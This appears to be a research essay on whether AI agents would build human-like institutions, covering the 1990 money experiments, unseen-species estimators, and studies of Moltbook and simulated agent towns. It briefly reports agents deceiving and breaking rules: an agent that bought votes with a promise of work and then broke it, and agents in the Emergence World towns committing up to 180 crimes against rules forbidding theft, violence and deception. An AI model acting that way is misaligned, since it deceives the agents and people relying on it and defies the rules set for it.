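|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-eater | grain | salt | 1 |
| Grain-eater | ice | grain | 20 |
| Ice-eater | salt | ice | 0.1 |

There were 50 agents of each kind, and each could store one unit of one good. In every round, the computer paired them at random. The two agents in a pair swapped goods if both agreed, then each decided whether to eat what it now held. Eating the right good earned 100 points, and an agent that ate anything immediately made a new unit of its own product.

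The programs started with none of this information. Agents of the same kind shared 72 trading rules, such as "if I hold grain and my partner holds salt, offer to swap", and 12 rules about eating. When several rules applied, the agent followed the one with the highest score. Rules that led to good results gained points, and some of those points went back to the rules that had made those results possible. A swapping rule could therefore earn a high score even if the reward came several rounds later.

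Within 1,000 rounds, the grain-eaters had learned to swap their ice for salt and then the salt for grain. Salt had become a medium of exchange, which they held about half the time although they did not want to eat it. Economists call this the fundamental equilibrium, because agents accept a good only if they want to eat it or it is cheaper to store than what they have.

Marimon and colleagues then raised the reward for eating from 100 points to 500. In theory, salt-eaters should now speculate, which means accepting ice as well, despite its high storage cost. A salt-eater holding grain can get salt only from a grain-eater who has some, and meets one in about 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of rounds. With ice, it can get salt from any ice-eater, and meets one in about 1/3 of rounds. Holding ice instead of grain therefore adds about 1/6 to the chance of eating, but ice costs 19 points more to store. The extra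 chance is worth about 17 points when the reward is 100, which doesn't cover the added storage cost, but about 83 points when the reward is 500.

The programs did not reach this "speculative" equilibrium. Salt-eaters were willing to take ice, but their rules about eating were too general to treat the goods differently, so they ate the ice for no reward. In another version of the model, where both equilibria were possible, the programs first traded in the speculative pattern and then moved to the fundamental one.

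In the most striking result, agents came to accept tokens in trade that were useless to everyone, in effect adopting paper money. Marimon and colleagues had handed out 48 tokens, which agents could store without penalty but were not allowed to eat. A similar run in which salt could be stored almost without penalty did not settle into a stable pattern, probably because salt was too good a substitute for the tokens.

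### How far the money result reaches

Other work confirmed the main result and showed that the missed equilibrium depended on how the programs learned. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a modern re-run with published code, again reached the fundamental equilibrium and missed the speculative one. It warns that some runs with random starting rules instead settle into a pattern with little trade. In 1989, Marimon and John Miller reached the speculative equilibrium in 25 of 30 runs using a different learning method.

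*Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000) reviews two further successes. Erdem Başçı's programs reached the speculative equilibrium in up to 89% of runs when the storage costs of ice and grain were closer together and agents could imitate one another, though neither change was enough alone. Staudinger's programs always reached it when the difference in storage cost was small enough. Human volunteers in earlier laboratory versions had mostly failed to speculate, much like the 1990 programs. Kindler, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues later built a minimal model that can reproduce either the theoretical equilibria or, less closely, the human results (*New leads in speculative behavior*).

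Unlike today's language models, these programs had learned nothing from human writing, so they could not have copied the idea of money from us. This makes the result unusually good evidence for the narrow answer. But the programs had few alternatives to money, because they could not lend, steal, keep accounts or look up what a partner had done before. Kocherlakota proved that a complete shared memory can take the place of money, and these programs had no such memory. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents without a shared memory will find a medium of exchange, but it did not test agents that have one.

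Money is also more than a medium of exchange. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticises models in this tradition for equating the two and saying little about money as an institution. None of the programs had to work out who may issue tokens, how to settle debts or what to do about forgeries.

Familiarity with money may not be enough for language-model agents to adopt it. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each agent one good and assigned it another to obtain. Barter worked in small groups, but fewer than half of the attempts succeeded in groups of 8 to 12. A central planner helped slightly. The agents could also write IOUs and said that using them as money would be sensible, but the IOUs never circulated as money. When the researchers supplied an exchange with bids and offers, every agent got the good it was seeking. The less-informed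 programs of 1990 did come to use money, perhaps because they had many hundreds of rounds of trial and error in which to change their habits.

### Limits on any agents and limits on humans

Some of the limits behind human institutions come with having a human body and mind, while others apply much more widely.

| Limit | Whom it binds | Institutions that respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | any agents | property, prices, queues |
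| Delay | any agents that are far apart | delegation, deadlines |
| Conflicting aims | any agents that want different things | courts, elections |
| Cost of checking | any agents that cannot verify everything | audits, deposits, reputation |
| Having one body | humans | one person, one vote |
| Forgetting | humans, and agents without lasting records | written accounts, money |
| Slow communication | mainly humans | layers of managers |
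| Death from old age | humans | inheritance |

Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, and a processor that performs a billion steps a second completes about 70 million in that time. Because of this delay, fast agents can't consult each other about everything. Millidge gives the extreme case of an AI that sends a copy of itself to another star and has to wait years for each reply. The copy must make its own decisions, and its aims may drift. Even an AI that deals only with its own copies would then need rules for delegating power and some way to limit that drift.

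Conflict is less inevitable among artificial agents than among humans, because a developer can give many agents the same goal. Agents with no reason to deceive each other also have less need to check each other, although they can still make mistakes. When goals do differ, some problems arise for any kind of agent. Arrow's theorem, for example, applies to any voters with unrestricted preferences.

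Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested some of these limits by removing them. They placed language-model agents in simulated worlds, with six agents in each. The agents needed energy to keep running and could earn it by solving three cybersecurity tasks a day. They could also send each other energy and elect a leader to assign the tasks. In a world without tasks, the agents talked and chose leaders but never transferred energy. When tasks were available, agents transferred energy in 10 of the 12 main worlds. Some agents also made loans, and some promised others work in return for votes. One agent that won an election this way broke its promise and later admitted it.

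The researchers then changed four worlds so that running out of energy no longer stopped an agent. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in comparable worlds, and gifts that kept another agent running disappeared. Agents still competed for the tasks, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of work. Removing the instruction to survive had much less effect than removing the energy limit, and agents still helped each other without that instruction.

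The result fits the claim that institutions respond to particular limits. Without the threat of shutdown, agents no longer supported those that were struggling, but they still competed for scarce work. The result is weaker evidence about which institutions agents would choose, because the researchers had supplied the elections and the means of transferring energy, and the models had been trained on a great deal of text about how people use both.

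## Inferring unseen institutions from the known ones

Most of our evidence about institutions still comes from past human societies, so it matters how many institutions the human record has probably missed. Biologists have studied the same problem for species since the 1940s.

The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once each, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes the method I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956 to answer this question. It alternately subtracts and adds these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on), up to the number of species caught 15 times, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

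*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes the number of species we will discover in a given time from the number we could ever discover. The dispute about institutions is mostly about how many there could be, which is much harder to estimate.

### Estimating what a sample missed

Suppose historians record how each of 100 societies settles land disputes, counting one form per society. They find 30 different forms. Twelve occur in only one society, four occur in two, and the other 14 occur in three or more.

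The chance that the next society has a form that isn't on the list is about 12/100. If the historians had studied the same 100 societies in a random order, the last one would have given them a new form only if no other society shared its form, which is true of 12 of the 100. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the number of forms that occur once, *f*₁, divided by the number of cases, *n*.

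In 1984, the statistician Anne Chao published a way to estimate how many forms are missing. Suppose that the rarer forms are all equally common, and that a sample of 100 societies contains each of them λ times on average. The numbers of forms that occur zero, one and two times should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Since 12 forms occur once and four occur twice, λ/2 = 4/12, so λ = 2/3. Dividing 12 by 2/3 gives 18 missing forms. In general, if *f*₂ is the number of forms that occur twice,

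missing forms ≈ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Here that is 144/8 = 18, so the total is 30 + 18 = 48. (The exact formula multiplies the 18 by 99/100.) This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate, because 18 forms that each occur in two thirds of 1% of societies together account for 12% of societies.

Forms are rarely equally common, so 48 is a minimum. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, prove that when some forms are rarer than others, the formula tends to underestimate the number of missing forms and never overestimates it on average. Suppose that ten forms each occur in 2% of societies and another 100 each occur in 0.1%. A sample of 100 societies would contain about 12 of these forms once and three of them twice, much like the historians' sample. The formula would estimate about 22 missing forms, but the sample would have missed about 92.

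The known institutions give no corresponding maximum for the number of unseen ones. If another 1,000 forms each occurred in one society in a million, a sample of 100 societies would miss all of them about 90% of the time. It would be just as likely to miss all of a million forms that each occurred in one society in a billion. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993) report in *Estimating the Number of Species* that Good himself thought it usually possible to estimate only an approximate lower bound. Some methods give a total, but Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) point out in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* that these methods depend on the assumption that there cannot be arbitrarily many rare species. For institutions, that assumption is part of what is in dispute, and it is false if we count two rules as different whenever their fines differ by a cent.

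### How far ahead a sample can predict

The sum for Corbet's butterflies works because the future sample is as large as the past one. For a future sample *t* times as large, Good and Toulmin multiply the number of species caught once by *t*, the number caught twice by *t*², the number caught three times by *t*³, and so on. If Corbet had planned to return for four years instead of two, *t* would be 2. The six species he caught 15 times would then contribute 2¹⁵ × 6 = 196,608 to the sum, and one more or one fewer such species would change the forecast by 32,768.

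Orlitsky and colleagues reduce these swings by giving less weight to the common species. They prove that their method can predict further ahead, up to a multiple of the sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size, and that no method can do much better for every possible population. With a sample of a million cases, the method can predict only about three times as far ahead, relative to the sample's size, as with a sample of 100. Eriksson notes that predicting further requires an assumption about how common the rare species are.

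Even if artificial agents were just like people, we could not tell from a few hundred human societies how many institutions would appear in a million societies of agents.

### Copying, lost records and familiar names

*Saved in translation?* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods to estimate how many medieval tales of chivalry once existed in French and Dutch, given that only about 9% of medieval manuscripts survive. It treats each story as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. Chao's formula requires the sightings to be independent and each manuscript to be assigned to the right story. Both conditions are harder to meet for institutions.

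**Copying.** In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in many societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them copies of one case rather than separate cases. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

Copying makes a record look more complete than it is. Suppose a neighbour had copied six of the historians' 12 unique forms. There would still be 30 forms, but six would occur once and ten twice. The estimate of missing forms would fall from 18 to 36/20, or about two, even though people had invented the same number of forms.

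A better method would count only independent cases. If 60 of the 100 societies developed their forms independently, the chance that the next independent society has a new form is at least 12/60, or 20%, since the 12 unique forms cannot be copies of each other.

Real institutions spread by copying. *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (Rockmore, Fang and colleagues, 2017) traced legal ideas through 591 constitutions written between 1789 and 2008. Most recombined ideas from earlier constitutions, and only a few were highly innovative.

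Controlling for shared origins can remove much of an apparent pattern. In Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson's *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (2023), half of twelve published correlations between nations became compatible with no association after controlling for the nations' geographic and linguistic closeness. Treating each world region as a single case is an alternative, but it leaves only six to ten cases, according to *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress*.

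Some patterns in grammar remain after correcting for common ancestry and geographic proximity. Linguists have proposed many rules that link one feature of grammar to another. For example, languages that put the verb last tend to put words like "in" after the noun. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) tested 191 of these rules. The data supported 174 without any correction and 89 with it, and 60 of those 89 also passed a test of whether the two features had evolved together. A comparable study of institutions might find that copying explains many of the similarities between societies, but that some are due to real convergence.

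**Lost records.** Large, literate states leave laws, contracts and tax rolls, while a small society without writing may leave only postholes. If the historians' 100 societies are nearly all literate states, then the 12% chance of finding a new form applies only to the next literate state, not to the next band of foragers. The minimum of 48 is more robust, because any form found in a literate state also counts toward the total for all human societies.

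The bias may be large. Languages are a comparable case. There have been at least 500,000, and the linguist Balthasar Bickel estimates in *Quantitative Methods in Typology* that we know about 500. Survival is also uneven. Kestemont and colleagues found that stories told in both French and Dutch were less likely to disappear entirely, because a story lost in one language could survive in the other. Similarly, historians are more likely to know about an institution that many societies copied than one that a single valley used for a century, even if both worked equally well.

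An observer may classify an unfamiliar arrangement as the nearest familiar one, which lowers the estimate. Suppose the historians had labelled eight of their 12 unique forms "village council", which was already on their list. They would have 22 forms, with four occurring once and four twice, and the estimated total would fall from 48 to 22 + 16/8 = 24. Observers who treat every local variation as a new form make the opposite error. If the historians had split 12 extra unique forms off from common ones, the estimate would rise to 42 + 576/8 = 114.

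The formula is this sensitive because it squares the number of forms that occur once. When *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) doubled that number in simulations, the typical error of Chao's estimate rose from about 6 species to about 264. Biologists can sometimes use DNA to settle a doubtful identification. But two institutions can count as the same form or as different ones, depending on whether one compares their rules, outcomes or functions, so even a perfect record would not produce a single estimate.

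### A sample of one

Better records could reduce these problems, but every society in them would still consist of people who could not copy themselves. Gurney and Morstatter accept that the human record contains many observations, but argue that it is "of size one in the capacities that matter for agents".

Suppose one theory is that agents that can copy themselves would use the same 48 forms that people use, and another is that they would use those 48 and 1,000 more. Both theories make the same predictions about people, so studying a million more human societies would not change the odds between them. In the same way, nobody can learn how a drug's effect depends on its dose by studying patients who all took the same dose, however many there are.

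In Eriksson's extreme example of the species problem, all animals live in one cave. An expedition finds either every species or none, so past catches are no guide to what the next expedition will find. Institutions that only copyable agents can run are like the animals in that cave, because no human society could have found any of them.

The argument has a limit, because we can learn from causes as well as by counting cases. An engineer can calculate how far a beam would bend on the Moon without building anything there, since experiments on Earth have shown how bending depends on weight. Similarly, Kocherlakota proved what perfect memory does to money without observing a society with perfect memory. If we know why an institution exists, we may be able to predict how it would change if agents' capacities did. But this works better for known institutions than for ones nobody has thought of.

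The sample is also not quite of size one, because some of the relevant capacities have varied among people.

| Capacity | Variation in the human record |
|---|---|
| Remembering who owes what | large, from villages where everyone knows everyone's debts to cities of strangers with written accounts |
| Sending messages quickly | large, from runners to the telegraph and the internet |
| Living indefinitely, dividing and merging | some, because corporations can do all three |
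| Returning to an earlier state | very little; a court can annul a contract, but the parties still remember it |
| Copying oneself | none |
| Having others read one's code | none |

Writing is probably the best test of whether a change in capacity widens the range of institutions. It allowed land registers, bonds and written wills to bind people who had never met the original parties. These were new institutions, or at least new versions of old ones, so the range does seem to have widened. Yet many older institutions survived alongside them, and friends still lend each other money without a contract. The effect of writing is also hard to isolate, because societies with writing tended to be larger and richer.

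Insect colonies add some variation in bodies and family ties. But Gurney and Morstatter's claim holds without exception for copying and readable code, and much of the case for a wide range of possible institutions depends on those two capacities.

### Alternatives nobody has thought of

A defender of the narrow answer might argue by elimination that we have considered every institution copyable agents could use, and only the familiar ones work. The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a general problem for such arguments in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but this is reliable only if the true theory was among those they considered. Mizrahi sets out Stanford's argument in three steps.

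1. Past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives to theories that were successful at the time.
2. So present scientists probably fail to think of alternatives to today's successful theories.
3. So we should not believe today's theories insofar as they rest on ruling out alternatives.

John Stuart Mill raised this worry before Kyle Stanford's book did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Mill, who thought there were probably a thousand further hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them. His point applies well to copyable agents, since human experience contains so little that resembles them. Rowbottom's *Extending the argument from unconceived alternatives* applies the problem to methods, instruments and values as well as theories, so extending it to institutions is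 not a large step.

*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) discusses the objection that a community can succeed where each of its members fails. This objection is stronger for human institutions than for scientific theories, because thousands of societies have adjusted their rules by trial and error and may have found arrangements that no theorist would have imagined. But they were all searching for rules that worked for people, and the search for rules that work for agents with other capacities has barely started.

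Chakravartty (2016) replies that a more selective realism, committed to fewer claims, can escape the problem. For institutions, this would mean giving up the claim that our list is complete and defending a more modest one, such as that agents who compete for scarce goods need some rule for who gets them. A claim about what institutions must do can remain true even if we discover a new way to do it. The narrow answer is therefore easier to defend if we count institutions by function, but this defense concedes a good deal to anyone who counts them by rules.

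Mizrahi objects that Kyle Stanford's argument proves too much. Philosophers have also failed to think of serious objections to their theories, so by similar reasoning, we shouldn't believe philosophical arguments, presumably including Stanford's.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that our list may be incomplete, not how many institutions are missing. It also doesn't apply where researchers have checked every possibility. For example, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 norms in the basic reputation model, so nobody can have overlooked one there.

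### Recent human inventions

The argument's first step needs evidence that people in the past overlooked institutions that would have worked. Later inventions provide some.

| Year | Institution | What was new | Older relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1809 | Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman | parliament appoints someone to investigate complaints against officials | royal inspectors |
| 1989 | GNU General Public License | a software author uses copyright to keep later versions free to copy | copyright, common land |
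| 1991 | kidney exchange in South Korea | patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors | barter |
| 1995 | US market in sulphur dioxide permits | power plants trade a fixed number of permits to pollute | licences, commodity markets |
| 2009 | Bitcoin | strangers keep a shared record of payments with nobody in charge | account books, money |
| 2019 | quadratic voting by Democrats in the Colorado House | casting *n* votes for a bill costs *n*² tokens | giving several votes to one candidate |

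Some of these depended on new technology. Kidney exchange was impossible before surgeons could transplant kidneys, so it suggests that new capacities make new institutions possible. The ombudsman and quadratic voting are better evidence that people had not exhausted the institutions already open to them, since a Roman assembly, for example, could have used tokens to hold a quadratic vote.

This evidence is still weak, because the examples are hand-picked and nobody has a reliable count of new institutions per decade or of failed attempts to invent them. Each example also has older relatives, so someone who compares institutions by function could say that none of them is new. Rockmore and colleagues found a similar pattern in constitutions, with much recombination and little that has no ancestor. A steady supply of new combinations shows that people haven't tried everything, but not that many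 of the untried combinations are very different from the familiar ones.

Recent inventions can also depend on old limits. People invented quadratic voting for voters who can't copy themselves. Under this rule, someone who casts ten votes for a bill spends 100 tokens. An agent that made ten copies of itself, each with its own tokens, could have each copy cast one vote, for a total of 10 tokens.

### What evidence of a boundary would look like

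The absence of an institution from human history is poor evidence that it cannot work. If 3% of societies would adopt an institution, there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 independent societies has it. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one society in 1,000 would adopt it, historians would need about 3,000 independent societies without it, many more than they have. *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals* similarly concludes that comparing known languages can very rarely show that a grammatical rule has no exceptions.

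A proof is better for inferring unseen institutions because it doesn't depend on a sample of known ones. Arrow's theorem covers every voter who meets its conditions, including voters that don't exist yet, so it holds even if past societies copied each other or historians lost the records. But a proof applies only to what its model can represent.

For courts, firms and other institutions that are too complicated for a proof, the best evidence that no unfamiliar kinds exist would be a search that could have found one and did not. A failed search is stronger evidence the more likely it was to succeed. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a viable institution of some unfamiliar kind exists. If a search had an 80% chance of finding it but found nothing, the probability falls to about 17%. If the search had only a 1% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 49.7%.

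Researchers could estimate a search's chance of success by testing it on institutions they already know. They might leave escrow and auctions out of the examples they give the searchers, then see how often the search rediscovers them. This test works only if the searchers don't already know the answers from elsewhere, which is hard to ensure with language models. Some of the omitted institutions should depend on a capacity such as copying, because a search that reliably finds auctions could still miss every institution that only copyable agents can run.

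## What existing societies of AI agents show

Large populations of language-model agents now interact in public. Any institutions these agents build could serve as a second sample of possible institutions, alongside the human one, but only if the agents run them without people steering and arrived at them independently of us.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that works like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote posts up or down and start communities on particular topics, while people are only supposed to watch. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), someone who runs an agent on OpenClaw connects it to the site by adding a file of instructions from Moltbook. The agent then visits at regular intervals, downloads the site's current checklist and works through it.

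The size of this population depends on what one counts. At the end of January, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) cites security researchers who found the site's database unprotected and traced those agents to about 17,000 human accounts. Many agents never post. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, last revised in October, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) count about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

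Moltbook attracted interest from Meta, but most of its early agents soon fell silent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number active on a given day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined. By 9 March, 93% of agents with at least five posts or comments had been inactive for more than two days. (An agent that posts once a week could count as inactive on this measure.)

### Institutions within five days

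*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and concluded that in three to five days the agents developed "the same social institutions that human societies build". A keyword search of posts and comments found about 100,000 mentions of governance and almost as many of economic matters. Fifty communities dealt with religion. The best known was Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed faith with five tenets, 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

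Counting words is a poor way to detect institutions, because agents can discuss elections without any of them holding office. Other figures from the same data suggest that the talk reflected little real social organization, and Zhang and colleagues themselves write of an "illusion of sociality". Almost half of the communities became inactive within an hour of being created. About 89% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and no chain of replies was longer than four.

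Some researchers instead compared the pattern of replies with human networks. De Marzo and colleagues report that a few agents produce much of the activity and that attention to a post fades with time, as on human forums. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped 161,320 links among 17,417 agents, about as many as expected in a human network of that size, but the network was organised differently. A tenth of the agents received nearly half of the attention, and very active agents interacted mostly with inactive ones.

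The similarities are weak evidence of a society. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that a chain of about three replies connects the average pair of agents, but points out that short chains also occur in many networks that aren't social (electricity grids, for example).

The most consistent difference from human platforms is that agents rarely reply to those who replied to them. Holtz found that about 20% of links went both ways in the first three and a half days. Studies of longer periods found 3% or 4%. Zerhoudi and colleagues give 22% to 60% for human platforms, although the 22% is for people following each other on Twitter, not replying to each other.

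### Complaints without penalties

Researchers disagree about whether the agents enforce norms. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. In 130 of them, they found recurring kinds of post that a language model judged to be clear norms. They also had a natural test of enforcement when, on 9 February, agents flooded the site with 356,389 posts, 96% of that day's total, that each consisted of a line of code for a cryptocurrency token. In communities unrelated to such tokens, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of them complaints. Some came from communities that the flood had not reached.

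Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforce norms. Agents could downvote comments, but 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. Of the relations between messages that the researchers classified, 0.01% were conflict. The ten accounts that posted the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

These findings are compatible, because agents can complain about a post without penalising the offender. Token posts made up 57% of the million posts in Feng and colleagues' data. There was about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and complaints carried no penalty. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, a rule needs a sanction, so Feng and colleagues found at most a norm. It may not even be a norm, because agents that run on similar models and follow the same instructions could write similar posts without expecting anything of each other.

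### Detecting human prompting

Li argues that people were behind most of the episodes that made Moltbook famous, and looked for their influence in the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, originally every four hours or more for Moltbook, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person can tell the agent to post at any time, which makes the intervals irregular.

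Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same mean but give about 1.4. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% counted as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced.

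Li then identified the first account to post about each of six famous topics, and none was clearly autonomous. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. Manifestos against humanity began with an account of intermediate regularity, but they fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a shutdown that forced people to log their agents in again. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" echoed Moltbook's instructions. The evidence on supposed secret languages was unclear.

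Li's method has a serious weakness because it can mistake a change in the platform's schedule for human influence. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks that Li studied. If an agent posted on every visit for 40 hours under each schedule, without human intervention, it would have ten gaps of four hours and 80 of half an hour. Its coefficient of variation would be about 1.2, so Li would class it as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, often with gaps of less than a minute, but interpreted it as a sign of automated scripts.

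Li checks the method mainly against the shutdown, but reports in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that autonomous agents did. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the times listed are 68 hours apart. The figures of 15% and 55% are therefore unreliable.

The evidence that people were heavily involved is better. Li cites journalists who found that anyone could post as any agent through the exposed database, and a researcher who found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Four accounts, probably under common control, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's early data, typically 12 seconds apart when they commented on the same post. Lee and colleagues conclude that public traces are not enough to determine how much Moltbook's agents decide for themselves, and that no population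 of AI agents yet qualifies as a full society.

### Missing instructions and short memories

Holtz leaves open whether Moltbook's agents merely imitate human conversation or have a different kind of social life. A different kind would support the view that the space of possible institutions is large, but there are more ordinary explanations for most of the ways Moltbook departs from human patterns.

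The checklist in Moltbook's instructions influences what agents do on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to measure the effects of changing them. When the site capped what new agents could do on their first day, the average agent's first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4. When Moltbook added an instruction not to post just because time had passed, the number of posts fell by 48%. Advice outside the checklist had little effect. Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, yet 97% of comments received no upvotes.

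The checklist may also explain why agents so rarely held conversations. About 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and until around 1 March the checklist had no step for looking for replies. Adding the step made no difference in the four days of data that followed, so the instructions may be only part of the reason.

Memory could be another part of the explanation, since returning a favour requires remembering who did it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that kept no lasting memory between visits. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, say the agents did have individual memories, but found that they hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, and that the community had no shared memory of who its influential members were. A forum of people with amnesia would also have few lasting friendships, but that would not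 make it a new kind of institution. The pattern might disappear if developers gave the agents better memories.

### Recalled or rediscovered

Even if no person had touched Moltbook after it opened, its agents would still have learned from text that includes constitutions, contracts and arguments on Reddit. When language models set up something that looks like a court, they may be recalling courts rather than reinventing them. This is an extreme form of Galton's problem, the difficulty of telling borrowed institutions from independently invented ones, because every agent has learned from text about other societies' laws.

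If ten groups of agents had to settle disputes and all ten appointed a judge, that would be only weak evidence about whether the space of possible institutions is small or large. We would expect the same result if judges were the only arrangement that worked, or if a thousand arrangements worked and the models chose the one they had read about most. An unfamiliar institution would be more informative, because it would be harder to explain as something the models had read about.

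To tell whether agents are recalling an institution or rediscovering it, researchers can study agents that never learned from human text. The trading programs that came to use money in 1990 are an example. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later one, Melting Pot, in which neural networks face problems of cooperation and choose from a fixed set of actions. But such agents can't draft a contract or argue a case, so they can test only simple institutions. Researchers could instead train a language model on text with every mention of, say, auctions removed. Removing every trace would be hard, because bidding turns up in novels, news reports and descriptions of card games.

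Researchers could also look for institutions that are absent from the training data. They would have to search a vast amount of text to confirm that an institution is absent, and the test stops working for later models once someone publishes the idea. For example, the training data for a 2027 model may well include a description of Gurney and Morstatter's heir institution.

A third approach is to change the incentives. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, agents almost stopped sending each other energy once running out no longer shut them down. Agents that were only reciting human customs would probably have kept sending it. But human writing also explains when customs are useful, so a model could have learned both the institution and when to use it. A harder test would make the familiar institution fail. For example, agents that can easily copy themselves could vote on a budget under "one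 agent, one vote". If they kept the rule even as copies decided every election, they would probably be recalling it. If they replaced it with something that worked, they would at least have been solving the problem they faced.

### Conventions that nobody could recall

Training on human text is a less convincing explanation when agents agree on something arbitrary. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents at random. Each agent chose a name from a list, and both gained if they chose the same one. The agents could see only their own recent rounds, yet whole populations came to use a single name. They could have learned from human writing to repeat what had worked before, but not which name to choose.

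This experiment is close to the test for chance described earlier, in which identical groups face the same task. If chance alone decided the outcome, each name would win equally often, but populations favoured some names even when individual agents had no initial preference. That can happen if, for instance, agents give up one name more readily than another after a mismatch. So reruns were more alike than one would predict from studying single agents.

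A shared name is an equilibrium, like driving on the right. It involves no positions such as judge or treasurer, and the only penalty is a failed match. Lee and colleagues add that the agents were otherwise alike, so none had aims that conflicted with the convention.

### Five towns with the same laws

The Emergence World experiment of 2026 gave agents much more to work with. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI built five copies of a simulated town and ran each for 15 days with ten agents. The agents had lasting memories, more than 120 tools and over 40 places to visit. Any agent could make a proposal at the town hall, and proposals needed 70% of the vote to pass. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. However, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that nothing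 apart from the shared rules made agents comply.

The towns differed only in the language models behind the agents. The count of 180 crimes comes from Angelo (2026) in *Fortune*, and the rest from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | rose steadily to the end | moderate, 55–85% in favour |
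| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 180 | few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | no votes |
| All four together | 3 | rose quickly, then levelled off | the most votes, about 55% in favour |

All five towns started with the same institution if we count institutions by their written rules, but we would find several if we counted regular behaviour instead. In Gurney and Morstatter's terms, the institution's place on the chart was the same in each town, but the agents' aims and ways of deciding differed.

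Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times. The numbers varied between runs, but runs of the same version ended in much the same way, so chance seems to have mattered less than which model the agents started with. This would fit Beatty's second kind of contingency. But the models also differ in ability. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and its agents may have died because they could not manage their energy, in which case we would learn little about institutions from their deaths.

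The high level of agreement in the Claude town is also hard to interpret. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, although they think the number of votes suggests real engagement. The ten agents may also have agreed because they all ran on the same model. When agents on different models shared a town, support fell to about 55%, well short of the 70% that a proposal needed to pass.

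The researchers supplied the town hall, the voting and the first constitution, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents use familiar institutions than of which ones they would invent. But unlike any human electorate, the agents could vote to create a new adult member. Only the mixed town seriously tried to do this. After several deaths, its agents approved a newcomer called Lux, adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to greet it. Lux never appeared, although the town hall recorded the proposal as implemented.

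## Searching for new institutions by experiment

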